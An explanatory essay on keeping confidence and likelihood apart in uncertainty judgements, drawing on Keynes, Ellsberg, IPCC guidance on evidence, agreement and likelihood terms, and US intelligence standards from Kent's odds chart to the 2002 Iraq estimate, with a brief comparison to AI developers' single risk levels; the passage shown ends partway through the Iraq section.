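# Confidence and likelihood as separate judgements in IPCC reports, US intelligence and AI risk levels

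## How does being sure differ from thinking something likely?

People who advise others on uncertain matters judge both how likely something is, such as a war within the year or two degrees of warming, and how well supported that estimate is, whether or not they write both judgements down. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments, and the US intelligence agencies each use separate terms for the two judgements. Companies that build advanced AI models also publish judgements of danger, often as a single level such as "High" or "Critical".

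Two coins show the difference. Someone has tossed the first coin 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads. The second belongs to a stranger at a fair, and nobody else has seen it land. It may well be weighted, but we can't tell which way. For both coins, the sensible estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%.

If each coin is now tossed ten times and gives eight heads, the estimate for the first coin should barely move, to 50.03% (5,008 heads in 10,010 tosses). The estimate for the second coin depends on what one assumed at the start. If every degree of bias seemed equally plausible, the chance of another head rises to 75% (9/12) under Laplace's rule, which adds one to the heads and two to the tosses before dividing. Someone who began by thinking that most pocket coins are nearly fair would raise their estimate by less, but still by much more than for the first coin.

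Even before the extra tosses, a bet on a run of heads has different odds with each coin. The chance of ten heads in a row is about one in a thousand with the first coin and, on the same assumption about bias, one in eleven with the second.

### The terms

Likelihood is the probability that an event happens or a statement is true, expressed as a number or as a word tied to a range of numbers. Confidence is a judgement of how well the evidence and reasoning support a finding. Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. A risk level is a category on a scale of how dangerous something is.

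"Confidence" is the troublesome term because it already has other meanings in ordinary speech. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton considered three of them while trying to work out what US intelligence agencies had meant by the word in a 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. The first is a feeling of being sure. This feeling is a poor guide to accuracy because it keeps growing as people gather information, while their chance of being right soon stops improving. People form a view early, then either fit each new fact into it or dismiss the fact.

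The second use is as a synonym for likelihood. A fan who says he is "highly confident" that his team will win the Super Bowl means that he thinks a win is likely. In the technical sense, an analyst can have high confidence in any probability, high or low. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, point out that an analyst should be highly confident that a tossed coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, and that a card drawn from a shuffled deck has a three in thirteen chance of being a face card.

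The third use comes from statistics, and Wheaton thought it was the closest to what the agencies intended. Suppose a poll puts a candidate ahead by 61% to 39%, plus or minus three points. At the usual 95% level, this means that if pollsters drew many samples in the same way and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true figure. The margin covers only chance variation between samples. A poll of 100,000 readers of a motoring magazine would have a margin of about 0.3 points, but it would still be an unreliable guide to how the country will vote, because those readers may not be typical of voters. When climate assessors and intelligence analysts state their confidence, they have to account for this kind of weakness in the evidence as well.

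### Keynes and the weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes devoted a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) to the distinction, though he began by admitting that he was unsure how important it was. Keynes treated a probability as a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence (Peden, 2021, *Probability and arguments*). More evidence can raise or lower the probability, but either way, Keynes wrote, "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called the size of this basis the weight of the argument. Speaking loosely, he said that probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, and weight measures their sum. With five equally good witnesses on each side of a claim, the difference is the same as with fifty on each side, but the sum is a tenth as large.

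His own illustration was an urn of black and white balls. In one case we know the colours are equally common, and in the other we know nothing about the proportions. The chance of drawing white is a half in both cases, but the weight is greater in the first.

Keynes denied that a weightier estimate is more likely to be right. Suppose an insurer who knows only a driver's age puts the chance of a crash this year at 5%, then reads the driver's record and lowers it to 2%. The first figure was still correct given what the insurer knew at the time. A claim and its denial also have equal weight, so a 20% chance of rain is exactly as well founded as the 80% chance of a dry day.

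He also distinguished weight from statistical error. More data usually narrows the range of plausible answers, so error usually falls as weight rises, but not always. In his counterexample, an unknown quantity might be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with 5 the most probable. New evidence then rules out 6 and 7. This adds to the evidence but leaves only alternatives that are further from the best guess.

Keynes gave no way to measure weight. He thought the weights of two arguments could be compared only in special cases, most clearly when one argument rests on all the evidence behind the other and some more. Nearly a century later, Peden (2018) wrote in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* that there was still no generally accepted way to formalise the idea. Keynes also had doubts about the practical use of weight. He found it plausible that people should consider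 it when making decisions, but he had trouble thinking of a clear example. They could be advised to collect more evidence first, but he saw no principle for deciding when to stop.

Keynes returned to the idea in his later *General Theory*. According to *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), he warned there against relying heavily on "very uncertain" matters, and added in a footnote that he did not mean "very improbable" ones. The footnote refers back to his earlier chapter on weight.

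### Ellsberg's two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), published forty years after the *Treatise*, Ellsberg used much the same pair of urns to pose a question about bets. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in proportions you don't know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

With either urn, people typically do not care whether they bet on red or black. But when asked which urn they would rather use, most pick Urn II, both for a bet on red and for a bet on black.

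This is awkward for the theory of the statistician L. J. Savage, on which a person's bets reveal the probabilities in that person's head. Preferring Urn II for red should mean that red is more probable from Urn II than from Urn I. Preferring it for black should mean the same about black. Add the two inequalities together:

P(red from II) + P(black from II) > P(red from I) + P(black from I)

Every ball is red or black, so each side must equal 1. These choices would therefore require 1 > 1, so no set of probabilities can produce them.

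Ellsberg attributed the difference to ambiguity, a quality of a person's information that depends on its "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'" and governs how much confidence the person has in an estimate. His account is closer to what assessors now mean by confidence than Keynes's concept of weight, which always increases with relevant evidence. Ellsberg noted that ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources are unreliable or disagree. For example, if a panel has nine studies pointing one way and then receives a large, careful tenth pointing the other, the new study adds weight but may well reduce the panel's confidence.

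He also proposed a rule to describe the choices. Let *est* be the expected payoff on your best estimate of the probabilities, *min* the lowest expected payoff on any estimate you would still call reasonable, and ρ (between 0 and 1) your confidence in the best estimate. Then score each bet as

ρ × *est* + (1 − ρ) × *min*

and take the highest. Here is how it works for the two urns, with dollars as the measure of value. Urn II scores $50 whatever ρ is. For Urn I the best estimate gives $50 and the worst case, an urn with no winning balls at all, gives $0. With ρ at three quarters, Urn I scores $37.50; with ρ at one quarter, $12.50. Likelihood and confidence enter as separate inputs, and the second changes the decision while the first stays put. The rule also fits something else that Ellsberg reported: many people would still bet on red from Urn II after its red balls had dropped to 49.

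None of this shows that people *ought* to choose this way. A defender of Savage will object that the best estimate already weights the bad cases by their probability, so the rule counts them twice. Ellsberg took this objection seriously, but replied that a cautious person with a lot at stake may reasonably ask how badly things could go if the estimate is wrong. He counted himself among such people and refused to call them irrational, but he did not claim to have shown that they were right. His evidence came from informally putting the question to colleagues. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's axioms or said that they would, while Savage himself broke them and, on reflection, stood by his choice. The behaviour has held up since. *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences* (Camerer and Weber, 1992) reviews a large body of evidence that people prefer to bet on events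 they know more about, even when their beliefs about the odds are held constant.

A less contested reason to care about confidence is that it bears on whether to find out more before acting. Even a strict follower of Savage can accept this. In the coin example, suppose you could watch one free toss before betting on the next. With the well-known coin, the free toss would be worthless. With the stranger's coin, if every bias was equally plausible to begin with, betting on whichever side just came up wins two times in three. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same point about policy. An estimate that a dictator has an even chance of falling may rest on abundant evidence pointing both ways or on very little evidence. In the second case, one more report could change the estimate a good deal, and a government that can safely wait might prefer to.

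### Four combinations

If likelihood and confidence can vary independently, there should be ordinary examples of every pairing, and there are. (Whether they remain independent under closer analysis is a harder question.)

| | Well founded | Poorly founded |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | The 8:15 train will arrive on time. A commuter has kept a record for six years, and it nearly always does. | The new restaurant will be good. Two friends went in its opening week and liked it. |
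| **Unlikely** | This house will burn down this year. Insurers have decades of claims on houses like it, and few burn. | These wild berries are poisonous. A fellow walker, who sounded fairly sure, said that they were not. |

People often misread the bottom row because "unlikely" sounds reassuring in both boxes. In the 2007 estimate that puzzled Wheaton, the agencies called it unlikely that Iran would be able to enrich enough uranium for a bomb by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote four statements that fit this wording. The statements put the chance at either 10% or 40%, each with either high confidence based on reliable information or low confidence based on speculation. A minister might reasonably respond differently to each.

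### One level for everything

That table still leaves out severity. The fire and the berries matter because they could kill someone, and a late train could not. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat the significance of a possibility as its likelihood multiplied by its consequences, which is the usual way of combining them. But the product doesn't show whether a loss is likely and small or unlikely and large. A 50% chance of losing $200 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected loss of $100, but the first calls for some spare cash and the second for insurance.

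A graded risk level discards more information, because it rounds the result to one of a few steps and because assessors may also raise or lower the level because of their doubts. If likelihood, severity and confidence were each graded only high or low, there would be eight combinations, and some of them would have to share a label on a four-step scale.

A city might rate three of its bridges "High" for different reasons, and the mayor couldn't tell from the labels what each bridge needs. The first is a footbridge over a shallow stream. Inspectors have found rot, and it will probably give way, which might leave someone with wet feet or a broken ankle. The city should mend it. The second is a motorway bridge in good repair, which engineers know thoroughly. A collapse is very improbable but would kill dozens, so the city should keep heavy lorries off it. The third is another motorway bridge,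 but nobody has looked inside it for thirty years. The city should send inspectors and possibly close the bridge until they report.

A single label is quick to read, and if "High" always triggers the same precautions, nobody has to argue about them on the day. But the label can mislead people about the third bridge. Its inspectors may have chosen "High" because they could not rule out a serious fault. This is a precautionary designation, which AI developers sometimes use for their models. A mayor who doesn't know this may think the inspectors found the bridge to be weak. A mayor who knows only that the bridge has not been inspected may add a margin of caution to the one already included in the rating. And if the rating drops to "Medium" a year later, residents will not know whether engineers strengthened the bridge or only inspected it.

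## How does the IPCC assign confidence and likelihood?

Volunteer scientists write the chapters of IPCC reports by reading the published work on a topic and describing what it supports. The IPCC does no climate research of its own. The scientists form three groups: Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. Each group's report comes with a short Summary for Policymakers, which the member governments approve line by line.

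Many sentences in these summaries contain an italicised phrase such as *high confidence* or *very likely*. *Background material*, a workshop briefing by Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026), explains that delegates can argue about the phrases, but the scientists make the judgements. Since 2010 the scientists have followed the rules in the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010).

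Suppose a chapter team has to say how warming will affect the cod catch in one northern sea by 2050.

### From evidence to confidence

The team starts by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust. It considers the types of evidence (theory, measurements, model results, expert judgement), how much there is, how good it is and how consistent it is. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good work agree. Suppose twelve studies all predict a smaller catch, but ten of them rely on the same ocean model. If that model is wrong, all ten studies are wrong, so the team rates the evidence as medium.

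Next it rates agreement as low, medium or high. This means agreement across the scientific community, not just among those doing the rating. It also differs from consistent evidence, because all twelve studies could give the same answer while fisheries scientists still dispute whether the shared model handles migration properly. In this case few scientists dispute that, so agreement is "high".

The team then combines the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues drew a three-by-three grid for this step, with shading that darkens towards the corner where evidence is robust and agreement is high. The grid has no formula behind it. More evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence, but two teams that both wrote "medium evidence, high agreement" could choose different levels without breaking any rule. (How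 far teams differ in practice is a question that researchers have studied separately.)

When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report only those two ratings, without a confidence level. When evidence is robust or agreement is high, but not both, it assigns a level if it can and otherwise reports the ratings. The written rules don't cover three of the nine combinations, including medium evidence with medium agreement, although the intention was that teams should assign a level in those cases too when possible. One finding in Working Group I's 2021 report fell into this gap. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, reported "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that humans had contributed to ice loss from Antarctica, and gave no confidence level.

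At the other extreme, a team can state an overwhelmingly supported finding as a plain fact. The same summary calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, recounts that Saudi Arabia objected to "unequivocally" at the 2021 approval session. Delegates kept the word but agreed to apply it to the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the whole "climate system". German delegates, by contrast, asked why the finding that land would go on warming more than the ocean was only "virtually certain" and not a fact. The scientists replied that natural variability could hide the warming for a while.

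Whatever the team decides, its chapter must include a traceable account of the evidence, the agreement and the reasoning that led to the finding. A reader who doubts a "high confidence" in a summary can then look up the basis for it.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn teams that groups tend to converge on one view, become too sure of it, and stay too close to the figures in previous reports. One remedy is for each member to write down a private judgement before discussion. Experts also tend to underestimate the chance that their whole picture of a system is wrong. To guard against this, the cod team would ask what happens if the shared ocean model is missing something important, as well as how much its results vary from run to run.

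### What a confidence level does not mean

High confidence means that the team thinks the evidence and the agreement among experts support the finding well. It does not stand for a probability, such as 80%, and it is different from the "95% confidence" of a statistical interval.

This allows a team to have low confidence in a claim without thinking it is probably false. In 2021, for example, Allan and colleagues reported low confidence in long-term trends in how many tropical cyclones form, because limitations in the data make past trends hard to detect worldwide. The number of cyclones may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

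Under IPCC guidance, teams should report findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and should explain why they are doing so. Without such a limit, a chapter could fill up with weakly supported claims, since almost any conjecture qualifies for low confidence. The rule also means that whether a weakly supported finding is reported depends partly on how severe the outcome would be. For example, a report might include a poorly supported warning that the cod stock will collapse, but would probably leave out an equally poorly supported forecast that the fish will be slightly smaller.

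### When the team can give a probability

If the evidence allows, the team can go on to say how probable an outcome is. It might base the figure on statistics, on many runs of a model or on a formal survey of experts. It can then print the number or use a word from the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
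| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*\* Extra terms for use when appropriate.*

Most of these ranges overlap. "Likely" extends to 100%, so calling something with a 97% chance "likely" is correct but not very informative. Someone who assumes that "likely" stops where "very likely" begins will sometimes read the IPCC as less sure than it is. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so something with a 65% chance can still be called "likely". When a team has enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95% to any of the words.

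A team must not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". With Keynes's two urns, a team could use the phrase for the chance of drawing a white ball from the urn known to be half white. For the urn of unknown proportions, it should report that the evidence is limited and give no probability.

One argument against this restraint is that an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall will act on some probability whether or not the IPCC supplies one, and the scientists' rough guess may well be better than the engineer's. But people tend to drop the caveats when they repeat a printed figure, and "50%" looks the same whether it came from a thousand measurements or from none. The 2010 rules mostly favour restraint, but they also encourage teams to describe improbable, damaging outcomes, in numbers if possible and in words if not, because risk depends on consequences as well as probability.

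The most important rule about likelihood is that a team should normally have high or very high confidence in a finding before giving its probability. The team doesn't then have to state its confidence, so "very likely" on its own in an IPCC report implies high or very high confidence.

The IPCC has two scales but seldom uses both for the same finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues expected most findings to carry either a probability or a level of confidence. In the cod example, "the catch will *likely* fall" would imply high confidence, while "the catch will fall (*medium confidence*)" would give no probability. Readers need to know that a likelihood given alone implies high confidence to see that the first sentence contains two judgements. They also can't tell from that sentence whether a team left out its confidence level because it was high or because someone forgot it.

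The rules also suggest that teams rate a cause and its effect separately, particularly where the effect would be serious. The cod team, for example, might be unsure whether the sea will warm by three degrees but have high confidence that the stock would collapse if it did. A single rating for both judgements would hide how much the team knows about the fish.

### Choosing how precise to be

What a team should report depends on how much it knows. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe six situations, labelled A to F. The right-hand column of the table gives the rules, and the statements about cod are invented.

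| | What the team can say about the cod | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Warmer water may help or harm the cod, and nobody understands the balance. | Ratings of evidence and agreement, with no confidence level. Explain what would push the catch up or down. |
| **B** | The catch will fall, but the size of the fall is poorly known. | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the two ratings. |
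| **C** | The catch will fall by tens of per cent, not by a few per cent. | As for B. If the answer depends heavily on an assumption, rate confidence in the assumption too. |
| **D** | The catch will fall by between 10% and 40%. | A probability for that range if possible, otherwise only a confidence level. Explain what sets the two ends. |
| **E** | There is at least a 66% chance of a fall of between 10% and 40%. | The likelihood. Confidence should be high or very high and can go unstated. |
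| **F** | The team has a probability for every possible size of fall. | The whole distribution or a set of percentiles, on the same condition about confidence. |

In D, "between 10% and 40%" could mean the best and worst cases that anyone has modelled, or the middle of a much wider spread. A fishing town deciding whether to build a new harbour would want to know which. E adds a likelihood, so the town knows that up to a third of the probability lies outside the range.

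An earlier version of this list ranked the six situations, and authors were supposed to go as far down it as they felt appropriate. The 2010 version no longer ranks F above B. A team can have very high confidence in the direction of a change without being able to quantify its size, and for some subjects no one can expect more than that.

### How confidence lost its numbers

The IPCC had no common system for its first reports. According to *Uncertainty*, only Working Group I used uncertainty terms in the first assessment, and Working Group II added statements of confidence in the second. In 2000 Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance for all three groups and gave the confidence levels numerical values. Two of the groups used this guidance, but each chapter's authors adapted it to suit the work they were assessing.

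IPCC (2005), the next set of guidance notes, kept numerical confidence and put a likelihood scale beside it. Here are the two scales, with each confidence level next to the likelihood term it most resembles:

| Confidence | Chance of being correct | Nearest likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | at least 9 in 10 | Very likely | above 90% |
| High | about 8 in 10 | Likely | above 66% |
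| Medium | about 5 in 10 | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Low | about 2 in 10 | Unlikely | below 33% |
| Very low | less than 1 in 10 | Very unlikely | below 10% |

The confidence and likelihood scales measured the same thing when applied to a statement about an outcome. Confidence was supposed to be about whether a model, an analysis or a statement was correct, and likelihood about whether a particular outcome would occur. But if there is an 80% chance that the statement "the sea will rise by more than half a metre by 2100" is correct, there is an 80% chance that the sea will rise that much.

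The numbers also made low confidence in a claim equivalent to high confidence in its denial. Low confidence that the cod catch would fall meant a chance of about 2 in 10 that it would, and so a chance of about 8 in 10 that it would not. This conflicts with Keynes's point that a claim and its denial are equally well founded, and it left no level on the scale for a team that knew very little either way. Such a team had to use the separate ratings of evidence and agreement that the 2005 notes also provided. On the present scale, a team can have low confidence both that the catch will fall and that it will not.

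In the assessment that followed, published in 2007, Working Group I mainly used likelihood, Working Group II mixed likelihood with confidence, and Working Group III used only the ratings of evidence and agreement. The leaders of the groups met in California in July 2010 to address these differences and decided to revise the guidance. IPCC (2010), their report of the meeting, acknowledges that the line between the scales had not been completely clear, and that this had led to inconsistent use and confused readers.

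A few weeks later they had outside criticism to deal with as well. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published an independent review of the IPCC that August. The reviewers complained that authors had sometimes reported high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* lists their six recommendations on uncertainty beside the changes made in response. The reviewers wanted authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and only with sufficient evidence, to explain how they had reached each rating, and to print numbers beside the likelihood words. They also wanted authors to stop using the confidence scale to attach probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. (A claim such as "fisheries will face growing pressures" is so vague that it could hardly turn out wrong, and an 8 in 10 chance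 of its being correct tells nobody much.)

The 2010 guidance followed most of this advice. It kept the five confidence levels but removed their numbers. It also required teams to consider the type, quality and consistency of evidence as well as its amount. The 2005 scale had rated only the amount, from "limited" to "much", so a poll of 100,000 readers of a motoring magazine would have scored well. The change moved the IPCC from something like Keynes's weight to something closer to Ellsberg's ambiguity.

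The IPCC departed from the reviewers' recommendation that all three groups use the evidence and agreement ratings in their summaries. The 2010 rules require teams to rate evidence and agreement for every key finding, but let them put those ratings in the chapter and show only the resulting confidence level in the summary. This makes the summary shorter, but a minister who reads "medium confidence" can't tell whether there are few studies or the experts disagree. Those problems have different remedies, and more research might fix a shortage of studies fairly quickly.

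The IPCC also claimed that a scale without numbers would prevent people from reading confidence as a probability. That seems optimistic, because readers can still take "high confidence" to mean "probably true", as people do in ordinary speech, even though authors can no longer cite an official figure for it. Experiments with readers are a better guide to how people interpret the phrase than the wording of the rules.

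### Climate sensitivity: one range, two levels of confidence

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and stayed at that level. In 2021, Allan and colleagues gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a *likely* range of 2.5°C to 4°C (*high confidence*). They also gave a *very likely* range of 2°C to 5°C and, unusually, rated their confidence in each end separately, with *high confidence* in the lower end and *medium confidence* in the upper end.

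"Very likely" applies to the whole range, meaning there is at least a 90% chance that the true value lies between 2°C and 5°C. The confidence levels apply to the two ends. The scientists have strong grounds for thinking a sensitivity below 2°C is improbable, and weaker grounds for thinking the same of one above 5°C. So "5°C (*medium confidence*)" is a judgement about where the improbable values begin, not a forecast of 5°C.

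The difference in confidence between the lower and upper limits is useful to governments because new research is more likely to move the upper one. Well-founded evidence suggests that doubling carbon dioxide will cause more than 1.5°C of warming. A government that ignores the possibility of 6°C is relying on the upper limit, in which scientists have less confidence.

The medium confidence also departs from the usual rule that a likelihood is supposed to rest on high or very high confidence, so the scientists stated the lower level explicitly. They could have omitted "high confidence" for the other end, but they printed it to preserve the contrast.

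The 2007 assessment handled the same lopsided evidence differently. It called a sensitivity below 1.5°C very unlikely, but gave no probability for values well above 4.5°C, stating only that they could not be excluded. This was cautious, but it left readers with no idea how much weight to put on the worst cases. A limit of 5°C with medium confidence gives them a figure to plan with and an indication of how far to trust it.

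The scientists based their range on several lines of evidence, not on a count of climate models. The newest generation of models covered a wider range of sensitivities than 2–5°C, and their average was higher than the best estimate. Allan and colleagues traced the higher values to stronger warming effects from clouds in those models. The other evidence allowed the scientists to set a narrower range than the models alone would have given. Counting each model equally would have produced a result that looked like a probability but had weaker support.

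### Sea level: the rise that "cannot be ruled out"

One paragraph of the IPCC's 2021 summary contains three different judgements about sea level rise by 2100. It is *virtually certain* that the sea will continue to rise. If emissions are very high, it will *likely* rise to between 0.63 and 1.01 metres above its 1995–2014 average, with *medium confidence*. Under the same emissions, the IPCC has *low confidence* in a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, but says this "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes".

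The low confidence applies to the projections of how fast the ice could break up. It does not mean that the scientists doubt whether the rise is possible, or that they think 2 metres has a small chance, such as 5%. They did not give it a probability. The summary describes these ice-sheet processes as "low-likelihood, high-impact", which is confusing because "low-likelihood" is not on the likelihood scale and has no probability range. A reader who sees "low likelihood" and "low confidence" attached to the same outcome could easily take them for the same judgement.

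The summary's graph of sea level separates confidence from likelihood more successfully. A shaded band shows the likely range, and a dashed line shows what could happen if the poorly understood processes occur. The scientists left the line outside the band because they had low confidence in the projections behind it. For the same reason, they gave *likely* ranges for sea level but no *very likely* ones. To draw a band covering 90% of the possibilities, they would have needed to know how probable the extreme cases are.

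A figure of two metres of sea-level rise is worth reporting even though the evidence for it is weak, because a rise that large is a major concern and leaving it out can also mislead people. The 2007 assessment did not include rapid changes in ice-sheet flow. It mentioned the omission, but anyone who took only the headline range from the report would have missed the warning.

A town resurfacing its promenade can work from the likely range in the 2021 version, because it will have to resurface again in 20 years anyway. The builders of a port that should last into the next century might design a wall that their successors can raise, or choose higher ground. Like the mayor with the uninspected bridge, they have a reason to pay for some protection and for more research.

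### The rules for the next assessment

The IPCC does not appear to have published a successor to its 2010 guidance. Authors used it for the fifth and sixth assessments, the second of which finished in 2023, and it seems to remain in force for the seventh. In their February 2026 briefing, Skea and colleagues cite the 2010 note as the source for confidence statements and reprint its grid of evidence and agreement. They wrote the briefing for a workshop and the IPCC has not formally endorsed it, so it is good evidence of current practice but not official policy.

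Work on the seventh assessment is well advanced. IPCC (2026) invited experts to comment between 10 August and 2 October on the first full draft from Working Group I. Changes are still possible. One aim of the workshop was to advise on how systematic reviews, which search for and weigh studies by a fixed method, could strengthen the way authors assess uncertainty. The IPCC's general procedures are also due for review.

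In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues try to make the existing rules easier to apply when authors have to judge whether policies such as carbon taxes have worked. The team includes Michael Mastrandrea, the first-named author of the 2010 note.

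## How do US intelligence standards keep confidence apart from probability?

US intelligence analysts make the same two judgements as IPCC authors, but they should explain both. If they use a confidence level, they must put it in a separate sentence from the probability.

These rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. They are a small part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which also covers sourcing, bias and political independence. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with two later amendments that did not change the rules on uncertainty.

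### What the directive requires

An analyst who expresses a probability in words must choose them from one of two sets:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
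| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The two sets mean the same thing. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one, and those who mix them must add a note that the paired terms express the same probability. Otherwise, a reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next might look for a difference. The scale excludes 0% and 100%, so it has no term for certainty.

ODNI lists factors to consider when judging confidence but provides no scale. An analyst's confidence may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's own understanding of the topic. The IPCC's rules have no equivalent to this last factor. Because of it, a newcomer and a specialist could read the same file, agree on the odds and reasonably report different levels of confidence.

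Analysts should also tell readers what causes the uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in what the agencies know, and how far the judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would make them more or less sure.

The directive says that analysts who use a label such as "high confidence" must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. Suppose an analyst writes, "We have moderate confidence that the general is likely to attempt a coup this year." Some readers will take "moderate" as a comment on the sources, but others will think it weakens "likely" and conclude that the odds are about even. To follow the directive, the analyst could write, "The general is likely to attempt a coup this year. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because two reliable sources describe his plans but neither has spoken to him since March."

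The second version also has room for a reason, which is probably more useful to the reader than the label. But the rule only governs how analysts write. An analyst who has settled on "likely" may still add whichever confidence level seems to go with it, without considering the evidence separately.

### What high, moderate and low mean

The directive never defines high, moderate or low confidence. The best-known definitions come from the National Intelligence Council, which leads the writing of National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgements. It prints them in a box headed "What We Mean When We Say". The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), the estimate of that country's nuclear programme that Wheaton tried to interpret, defines the levels roughly as follows:

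| Confidence | What it generally means |
|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, or the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement, or both. The judgement could still be wrong. |
| Moderate | The information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but it is not good enough or well enough corroborated for "high". |
| Low | The information is of doubtful credibility or plausibility, or is too fragmentary or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or there are serious concerns about the sources. |

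The alternative in the first row matters because some questions are easy even without secret information. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a landlocked country will not launch an aircraft carrier next year. The alternative also lets analysts claim high confidence on thin evidence if they think the issue is simple enough.

Like the IPCC's present levels, none of these has a number attached.

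### Kent's chart of odds

The directive's bands resemble a chart that Sherman Kent drew up in the 1950s, when he sat on the board that reviewed national estimates. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) traces the chart to a misunderstanding over Yugoslavia. In March 1951 an estimate warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on the country that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

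Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording. Their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by matching five phrases to numbers:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

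Some colleagues liked the chart, and some laughed at it. A group whom Kent called the "poets" objected that he was giving language a false precision, and he gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt the chart. Estimates stayed vague for decades. Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found only 16 that expressed a probability in numbers, even counting phrases such as "close to even".

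Kent had no scale for confidence, and one of his own examples shows why that matters. A briefing officer describes a new airfield that a reconnaissance plane has photographed. He says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, because all the aircraft on it are military and the buildings look like those at known bases. He then says the country will "probably" turn it into a base for strategic bombers, though he has almost no evidence for this, only a sense that it would be logical.

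The two claims differ only in their odds on Kent's chart. A listener can't tell from "probably" that the officer has moved from reading photographs to guessing at another government's plans. Under the present directive, the officer could add that he has high confidence in the first judgement and low confidence in the second.

Kent reserved one word for cases where analysts could not estimate the odds. If something was important, and neither certain nor impossible, he wanted them to call it "possible", without adding "serious" or "distinct". The IPCC does something similar when it reports limited evidence and gives no probability. But analysts can use "possible" this way only when they have no estimate, so they can't use it to show that an estimate of 75% is shaky.

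Kent also noticed that writers liked to put "we believe" in front of "likely". On his scale each phrase meant about 75%, so a literal reader would multiply them and get 56%. He thought the writers only wanted to sound modest, and he ruled that "likely" should keep its usual odds. Some writers may have really doubted their evidence and had no other way to say so.

### Confidence before anyone defined it

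Analysts did talk about confidence in these years, but they used the word in several ways. An internal history by National Intelligence University researchers, released by ODNI (2024) after a freedom of information request, describes a 1953 paper on Soviet economic statistics. The paper recommended adjusting each figure to reflect how far analysts trusted it, much as a pollster gives a margin of error.

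In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the armed forces, tried reporting the two judgements separately. Its analysts gave a percentage for the chance that a judgement was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material. Kent had already described a similar two-part code, in which attachés marked their reports "A-2" or "C-3", with the number showing how far the content could be trusted. DIA dropped the trial, though in some later reports analysts mentioned that they had considered the strength of the evidence when choosing the odds. Readers of those reports got one figure and could not separate the two judgements.

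In 1984 a committee of weapons specialists produced a "Confidence Level Table" to help with a disputed estimate of Soviet chemical weapons. According to ODNI, the table matched expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability, so despite its name it was a likelihood scale, like the IPCC's confidence levels of 2005.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), published five months before the US invaded, made confidence levels a public issue. A box in the report sorted some of its main judgements into high, moderate and low confidence but did not explain what the levels meant.

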